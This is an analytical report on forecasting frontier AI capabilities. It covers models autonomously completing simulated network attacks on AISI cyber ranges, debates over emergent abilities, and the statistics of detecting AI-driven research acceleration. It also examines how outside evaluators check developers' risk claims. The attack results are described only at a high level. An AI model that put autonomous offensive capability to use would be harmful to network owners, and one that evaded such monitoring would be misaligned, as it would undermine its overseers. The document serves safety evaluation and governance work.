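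It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding weaknesses. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious weaknesses was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so a large part of the rise could have come from extra effort. Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, whose developers had already used other AI scanners. An analyst who measured only discovery might reasonably have concluded that nothing sudden had happened.

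The choice of tests and model version also hid the gap in exploit development at first. Some evaluators had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and several of their benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models. The difference became clear once researchers published harder benchmarks. New benchmarks can therefore reveal a jump months after it happened, although, like any index, they can also favour the newest models.

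Epoch AI's result is not independent of AISI's, because Epoch AI's cyber index includes AISI's hacking challenges and one of AISI's ranges. Epoch AI names AISI's ranges among the tests that contributed most to Mythos Preview's lead. The agreement between the two results is still some evidence, because the index also includes exploit benchmarks from other researchers, and Mythos Preview made large gains on those too.

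### A small gain can complete the attack

An attacker may gain very little from a break-in that stops halfway. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model succeeds at each with the same probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. The model then finishes the attack with probability p³² and completes p + p² + … + p³² steps on average.

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
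|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

Between the second and third rows, the success rate per step rises by only three percentage points, but the chance of a complete attack almost triples. The underlying skill has improved gradually, so a trend in the success rate per step would look smooth even though the number of completed attacks would appear to increase suddenly.

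AISI's results roughly follow this pattern. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times. The formula predicts about two finishes in ten for Opus 4.6 and between four and five for Mythos Preview. Both predictions are too high, probably because some later steps are much harder than the rest. Part of the apparent jump came from the scoring, but six extra steps in two months is still a large gain.

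The contrast was greater on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), the range has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, from June, failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed.

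Nobody could have predicted this jump from a plot of solved runs, which would have stayed at zero until it reached 100%. A partial score might have shown GPT-5.6 Sol getting closer. Even when every attempt succeeds, a test can still be used to measure progress through time and cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run for the two successful models as 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

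The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models direct access to internal services that they should have had to break in to reach. One of Windows' main protections was also off. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the design, warned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But these conditions can't easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same range.

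The December results also bear on AISI's open question from the spring. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been an isolated break, we would have expected a quieter period afterwards. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as calling the pace since April "striking" and saying it sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. The first statement fits the results. The second is weak support for a forecast, because in February AISI had seen no evidence that its 4.7-month trend was about to break.

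### How forecasts made in advance have fared

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The prediction was wrong, although the test was slightly unfair because the configuration error made the range easier than the one AISI had designed. AISI also underestimated cyber progress more generally in 2026, even though it kept revising its forecasts upwards, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

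Experts and skilled forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and for "superforecasters", who have strong records in earlier forecasting contests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their forecasts with what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given an 8.6% probability to this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%. On three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY), the experts had given probabilities between 21% and 44% to the results AI achieved by mid-2025, and the superforecasters between 7% and 20%.

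The people in that tournament used their judgement, and most of the progress they were asked about came from systems that did not yet exist. Their record is a reason to distrust intuition about AI progress, but it doesn't directly test extrapolation.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six extrapolation methods on past models and then predicted results for the start of 2026. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, was 87% for the best systems and 54% for models in a basic setup with little help for planning or tool use. The best published result at the end of 2025 was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored about 74% in a minimal setup. The forecast was somewhat too high for the best systems and about 20 points too low for the basic setup, apparently because newer models needed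 much less help from the software around them.

METR's time horizon can be checked the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes at its release in February 2025. Kwa and colleagues had found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, and at that rate it would reach 2.4 hours nine months later. A four-month doubling time, closer to the recent trend, would give 4.7 hours. METR measured 4.8 hours for Opus 4.5 that November. This matches the faster trend almost exactly, but the interval around the measurement, from under two hours to more than 20, doesn't exclude the slower one.

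Epoch AI's general index has been more predictable. Epoch's study of data up to December 2025 found that the top score had been rising by 15.5 points a year. Extending that slope from GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, gives 163 for June 2026, close to Claude Fable 5's score of about 162.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on Epoch AI's index, June 2026 | 163 | 162 |
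| METR time horizon in November 2025, doubling every 7 months | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours |
| The same, doubling every 4 months | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours |
| SWE-bench Verified, best systems, start of 2026 | 87% | about 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, basic setup, start of 2026 | 54% | about 74% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025, superforecasters | 2.3% likely | Achieved |
| Zero Energy solved by a model released in 2026 | No | Two models solved it |

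The list is not a random sample, because people are more likely to write about forecasts that failed badly. The choice of trend in the first and third rows is also easier to make with hindsight. In early 2025, an analyst had no decisive reason to prefer a four-month doubling time fitted to a few recent models over a seven-month doubling time fitted to six years of models.

Most of the inaccurate forecasts in the table were too low, but the forecast for the best systems on SWE-bench Verified was too high. A forecaster who tried to correct for past underestimates by assuming that AI would always beat the trend would have overshot on the general index, where a straight-line forecast did very well.

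### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Researchers have argued about sudden jumps since before the current measures existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 could do almost no multi-digit arithmetic, but performance rose sharply beyond a certain size.

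Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jump often comes from the metric. A test that gives credit only for a fully correct answer works like the chain of attack steps, because every part must be right. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 6% of the time. At 80% per digit it gets the whole answer right 41% of the time, and at 95%, 81% of the time. When they gave partial credit instead, many of the sudden rises became smooth. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent cases came from two all-or-nothing metrics.

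Later work has supported parts of both positions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stays at chance level until a model's training loss falls below a certain value, even when the metric gives partial credit, so not every jump comes from the scoring. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained small models on the task in question, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They could then predict where it would emerge in ordinary models with up to four times as much training compute. This gives useful warning, but it covers less than one large step in scale, and someone has to know in advance which ability to look for.

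The debate helps with forecasting more than with judging harm. If a sudden rise in completed attacks results from a smooth rise in steps completed, an evaluator who records the steps can anticipate the attacks, but the network's owner still goes from no successful break-ins to several.

### Why extrapolation still deserves weight

A broad index moves smoothly partly because it averages over many skills. If twenty skills each deviate independently from their own trends by 10 points, their average deviates by only about 2 points (10 / √20). This makes the average easier to forecast, but the same averaging can hide a jump in cyber skills.

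The calculation also depends on the deviations being independent. A new training method can improve many skills at once, as happened with mathematics and programming in reasoning models, and averaging then removes little of the jump. AI-driven acceleration would probably have the same effect, since better research methods would improve most of the skills in the index.

Even so, the jumps measured so far have been limited. When reasoning models arrived, capabilities jumped by about four months of progress at the pace that followed. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's own trend and about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for cyber skills, with an upper limit of 13 months. A forecaster who extended each trend would have been wrong by months rather than several years. AISI's task horizon may be an exception, because its tests were too short to measure the gap.

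Three jumps are too few to set an upper limit on the next one. They also happened while people did most of the research, so they may be a poor guide to a period when AI does most of it.

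## How to turn a trend into a risk decision

A developer that tests its capability trend for acceleration gets either an alarm or no alarm, and must then decide whether to add safeguards, delay a model or carry on. The test can raise a false alarm or miss a real acceleration for months. How much the result should affect the decision depends on how often the test is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

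### How far one result should move a judgement

Suppose an analyst starts from a 5% chance that AI has doubled a company's pace. The company has just released a model, and any doubling began with its previous release two months ago. If scores are as uncertain as Claude Mythos 5's, a standard test detects such a recent doubling only about 13% of the time. If the pace has not changed, the test still shows a rise 2.5% of the time.

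Bayes' rule gives the chance of a doubling when the test raises no alarm:

P(doubling | no alarm) = P(no alarm | doubling) × P(doubling) / P(no alarm)

= 0.87 × 0.05 / (0.87 × 0.05 + 0.975 × 0.95) ≈ 4.5%

The analyst has learned almost nothing. If 50 of 1,000 such companies have doubled their pace, the test raises an alarm at six or seven of those 50 and at about 24 of the other 950, so only about 21% of the alarms are correct. About 970 companies get no alarm, and 43 or 44 of them have doubled their pace.

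Waiting makes both results more informative:

| Months since the doubling began | Chance of detecting it | Chance of a doubling after no alarm | Chance of a doubling after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 13% | 4.5% | 21% |
| 4.7 | 50% | 2.6% | 51% |
| 6.7 | 80% | 1.1% | 63% |

The first row describes a doubling that has only just begun. No past score can reflect it, so an alarm is equally likely whether or not the doubling has begun.

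The analyst can also use the measured slope. In this example, the old pace is 15 index points a year and the doubled pace is 30. After two months, a measured slope of exactly 30 is only 1.4 times as probable if the pace has doubled as if it has not, which raises the probability of a doubling from 5% to 7%. After 6.7 months, the same slope is about 50 times as probable if the pace has doubled, which raises the probability from 5% to about 73%.

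An alarm also doesn't identify the cause. If there were a further 5% chance that something other than AI, such as a new computing cluster, had doubled the pace, the 63% in the last row would fall to 39%, because the test can't distinguish between the two causes.

In its April system card, Anthropic argues that if it detects no acceleration, it can be "reasonably sure" that there is no AI-driven acceleration. That confidence is justified only if the test would probably have detected one. Observing no acceleration is strong evidence against a doubling of the pace of progress that began a year ago, but hardly any evidence against one that began last month. Developers could make such reports much more useful by also publishing the chance that their test would have detected an acceleration.

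The starting figure matters too. An analyst who starts from 30% is still at 28% after two months without an alarm, and at 8% after 6.7 months without one. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has been 1.9 times the earlier rate, so a starting figure as low as 5% would be hard to defend for that company.

Such a statement can also be narrower than it sounds. In its September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. It also said its observations of the new model were consistent with its August risk report, which had mentioned "early signs of potential acceleration". Both statements can be true, but a reader who remembers only the first may think the trend was flat.

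### What the two mistakes cost

A company that acts on a false alarm pays for safeguards it did not yet need. A company that misses a doubling may build several more models without them. Suppose the second mistake costs R times as much as the first, and that acting in time would avoid the whole of that cost. If p is the chance of a doubling, acting is worthwhile when

p × R > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + R)

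With R at 10, the company should act once the chance exceeds 9%. In the invented case, it should therefore act if there is an alarm at two months, when the chance is 21%, but not if there is no alarm, when the chance is 4.5%. With R at 2, the threshold is 33%, so the company shouldn't act even if there is an alarm. With R at 30, the threshold is about 3%, so it should act whether or not there is an alarm.

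The two-month test can therefore change the decision only if R is between about 4 and 21. The 6.7-month test can change it if R is between 0.6 and 93. But if the doubling is real, a company that waits for the better test goes almost five more months without new safeguards.

Nobody knows R, and it varies with the response. Keeping records of what AI systems do inside the company is fairly cheap and is useful even if the alarm is false, so a small chance of a doubling can justify it. Halting a large training run costs far more and needs stronger evidence. This favours graded responses over a single threshold that triggers everything.

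A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, which loses revenue, staff time and ground to competitors, while its customers wait longer for better models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that a pause could also harm everyone else, because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument has some force against a long pause by one company, but much less against tighter security or better records. Anthropic accepts that the argument doesn't apply to a company far ahead of the rest. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

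A missed acceleration would mostly harm people outside the company. The policy lists threats to international security and rapid shifts in the global balance of power as dangers, and warns that faster AI research could very quickly bring on the others it lists, such as help with biological weapons.

Those people have no say in the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a role in the company's governance. The risk report needs approval from these two bodies only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other developers already pose. Decision-makers who bear all the consequences of one mistake but only a small part of the consequences of the other will tend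 to set R too low, even if they are conscientious.

### Triggers below the threshold

A developer can allow for delay and noise by acting before it reaches the threshold. For example, if the threshold is twice the old pace, it could add safeguards at one and a half times. This helps little if the developer waits for proof that its pace has reached 1.5 times, because a smaller change is harder to detect. In the example used for the noise calculations, it takes about nine months to have an even chance of detecting that change, compared with under five months for a doubling.

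A margin works better if it shifts the burden of proof, so that the company adds safeguards unless the data rule out a doubling. A company whose pace had not changed would then need 4.7 months of data for an even chance of doing so. METR's interval for Anthropic, from 1.5 to 2.8, does not rule out a doubling. Noisy data would keep a company on alert for long periods in which nothing had changed, but the company would also have a strong reason to reduce the noise, unlike when uncertainty works in its favour.

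Current rules provide early warning in different ways. Anthropic regards its threshold as an early one, meant to trigger in the first stages of a feedback loop. In its July policy, Anthropic also suggests that it "may be sensible" to introduce earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but does not commit to doing so. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework sets alert levels for its tests so that a model should reach the alert level before it reaches the threshold itself.

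Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the July 2025 text, signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability. Each company sets the size of its own margin.

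OpenAI's pace criterion requires a faster pace to last for several months, so the company can confirm it only after a long delay. Any earlier warning has to come from the framework's other criterion, the model's skill as a researcher.

### Tests on a schedule

A fixed schedule prevents a developer from choosing a convenient moment to test, deliberately or not. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all public models, and internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. It describes the situation on a date no more than 30 days before publication, which was 15 July for the August report. If Anthropic concludes between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

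A capability trend should include internal models because public releases can lag behind what a company already has. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A trend built only from public releases would not have included it.

Testing at fixed time intervals works poorly when the concern is the pace of progress. If the pace doubles, six months contain a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Tests triggered by growth in computing power adjust better. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

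However, a compute rule can miss gains that need little training, such as better tools around a finished model. Calculating effective compute also requires an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving, which is a large part of what the trend is meant to measure. The EU code lets signatories schedule lighter tests by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. A cautious company could use more than one measure and test at whichever point comes first.

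Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If each monthly test has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one over a year could be as high as 26%. The sequential methods used in medical trials can limit that chance, but they make detection slower.

### Forecasts before training

A developer that writes down the expected score before it trains a model can later separate progress it planned from progress it can't explain. An explanation found after the result is much less convincing than such a forecast. Suppose Anthropic had forecast that Claude Mythos Preview's larger size would lift it 5 points above the old trend. The actual 5.8 points would then have needed little further explanation. If the company had instead forecast a score on the trend, it would have had to explain the whole jump, and help from AI would have been one possible cause.

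A vague forecast can't be proved wrong, and a developer could avoid awkward surprises by always forecasting too high. But precise forecasts may reveal training plans, so the developer could deposit them with an outside evaluator, who would later publish how accurate they had been without giving the details.

Anthropic needs forecasts to apply its own threshold, because the threshold covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. Yet under the policy's section on looking forward, a risk report need only outline how the company will keep monitoring and reducing risks. The EU code is more specific and requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached, and to state their assumptions. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Signatories must submit it to the EU's AI Office,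 but the public may see only a summary.

### Tests on checkpoints

A developer can test a model before it is finished. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, recommends tracking perplexity on scientific and technical texts during training. Perplexity gives a continuous reading before ordinary benchmarks become useful. The Forum also describes running part of a benchmark first, then the full benchmark if the early results come close to an area of concern.

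The main drawback is that an early checkpoint can look weaker than the final model, because some skills appear only after fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. A later version of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that an earlier one had failed. Anthropic tests several checkpoints of each model and looks at the trend across them, but its practice varies. It ran its AI research tests for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version, which it considered representative. For Mythos 5.1, it skipped the automated AI research tests because its conclusions no longer depended much on them.

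Checkpoint tests can warn a company about a skill before its staff begin using the model. They can't measure how much the model will speed up research, because nobody has yet done research with it.

### Separate trends for separate risks

Separate trends for different skills would make it much easier to see a jump like the one in Mythos Preview's cyber skills. But each trend would draw on fewer tests, so it would be noisier. With five trends, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 12%.

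Tests in one domain can also rank models wrongly. In July, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic then had each model plan and run a 24-hour, $10,000 campaign to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One run of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs and stopped trying to avoid the near-identical protein. A second run delivered no designs and produced no output at all for its last eight hours. Anthropic treated this as evidence that Opus 5 was the weaker model for developing new biological weapons.

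thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no smart user would let the model sit idle for eight hours without stepping in. The relevant question is what a capable person could get out of it. The objection is reasonable, and three runs are too few to settle the matter. But the case does show that two models with similar scores on short tests can perform very differently on long projects.

The threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons as well as AI, but Anthropic currently evaluates only AI research, which it expects to be automated early. In its review of the company's February risk report, METR thought this assumption was probably right but asked for an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. Separate capability trends for each field could provide some of that evidence.

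### Signals from inside the company

A company's own staff can change how much they use AI before any benchmark score changes. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic argued that if the model had been a large practical advance for AI research, the company's usage data should have shown more signs of adoption, but the data showed no sudden change. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on the capability index. It isn't conclusive, since staff may take time to change their habits and many could already have been using Mythos 5 for the same work.

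METR recommends that Anthropic also report its algorithmic efficiency over time and its spending on different research inputs. These figures could change before model scores do. They could also help identify what is driving progress, because if algorithms improved faster than spending on staff and compute grew, the difference would need another explanation.

Only developers can collect internal measures, and they have good commercial reasons to keep them secret. They might also stop publishing a measure once its results become uncomfortable. Outside access is therefore more important for internal measures than for public benchmarks.

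### What outside evaluators have been able to check

METR's review of the February risk report shows roughly how much outsiders can check when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR the questions from its staff survey, details of its follow-up conversations, some results of its monitoring for acceleration, index results and examples of mistakes by Claude Opus 4.6. METR could also draw on an earlier review. For that review, it had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

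A survey of 16 employees was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. It asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have had to choose it, although 40% is far too high to rule out the capability. The survey's title and introduction also made clear that the company would use the answers to decide whether to rule out a capability level. METR thought this might have encouraged lower estimates.

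Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Readers of the public report could not have discovered this, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it.

METR also identified a gap in the argument. AI that can't replace researchers might still carry out all their engineering and experiments while people choose the direction, which could accelerate progress enormously. Evidence against full automation therefore doesn't rule out a doubling of the pace of progress.

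In conclusions published on 8 May, METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

The review process was slow. METR received the materials on 6 March and sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic's staff had spent more than ten weeks using Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the review did not cover.

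Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review but did not, and it removed nothing from the text. It had let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive details.

Epoch AI has mostly worked from public scores. These let it refit the index, try other breakpoints and compare developers, but they don't cover Anthropic's internal benchmarks, unreleased models or compute records. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that METR and Epoch AI tested the model before release and that it used their findings in its risk assessment, but its account of the testing doesn't include those findings. METR saw much more during its autumn investigation, but could not publish most of the key evidence.

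The July policy requires a full outside review only if the risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers of the public version can't properly judge its conclusions. The reviewer then receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days.

A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. So Anthropic's judgement about its own trend helps determine whether an outsider has to check that judgement. In November, Anthropic declared that the company as a whole had crossed the threshold, but that Mythos 5.2 had not. The July wording does not make clear whether this makes an outside review of the next risk report compulsory.

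The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway. This voluntary arrangement has worked so far, but it depends on the company continuing to agree.

### Questions to ask about a trend claim

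In the Opus 5 card of 24 July 2026, Anthropic said that it had not observed "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of its AI progress. A reader could test this claim with six questions.

1. What could be true without contradicting the claim? The pace could have risen by a factor of 1.8, doubled only in June, or doubled mainly because of extra compute. Anthropic denies only an acceleration that is sustained, attributable to AI and at least twofold.

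2. How likely was the test to detect a doubling? Anthropic gave no figure. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for five months. Even if the pace had doubled on their first day with it, the calculation above gives the test only about an even chance of noticing by July. The interval around Opus 5's score was also slightly wider than the one assumed there.

3. Did the company follow rules it had set beforehand? Not entirely. Opus 5 had the highest score so far, but Anthropic left it out of the slope calculation. Including it would probably not have raised the ratio.

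4. Does evidence of another kind agree? Anthropic's internal measures also fell short of a doubling, which supports the claim, but the company published few of them.

5. Does the claim cover the future? No. It concerns only what Anthropic had observed, while the policy also counts a doubling the company expects.

6. Has anyone outside the company checked it? METR did so when it reviewed the August risk report. The factor of 1.97 that it calculated from Anthropic's figures makes the claim literally correct by a margin of 0.03, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own later estimate.
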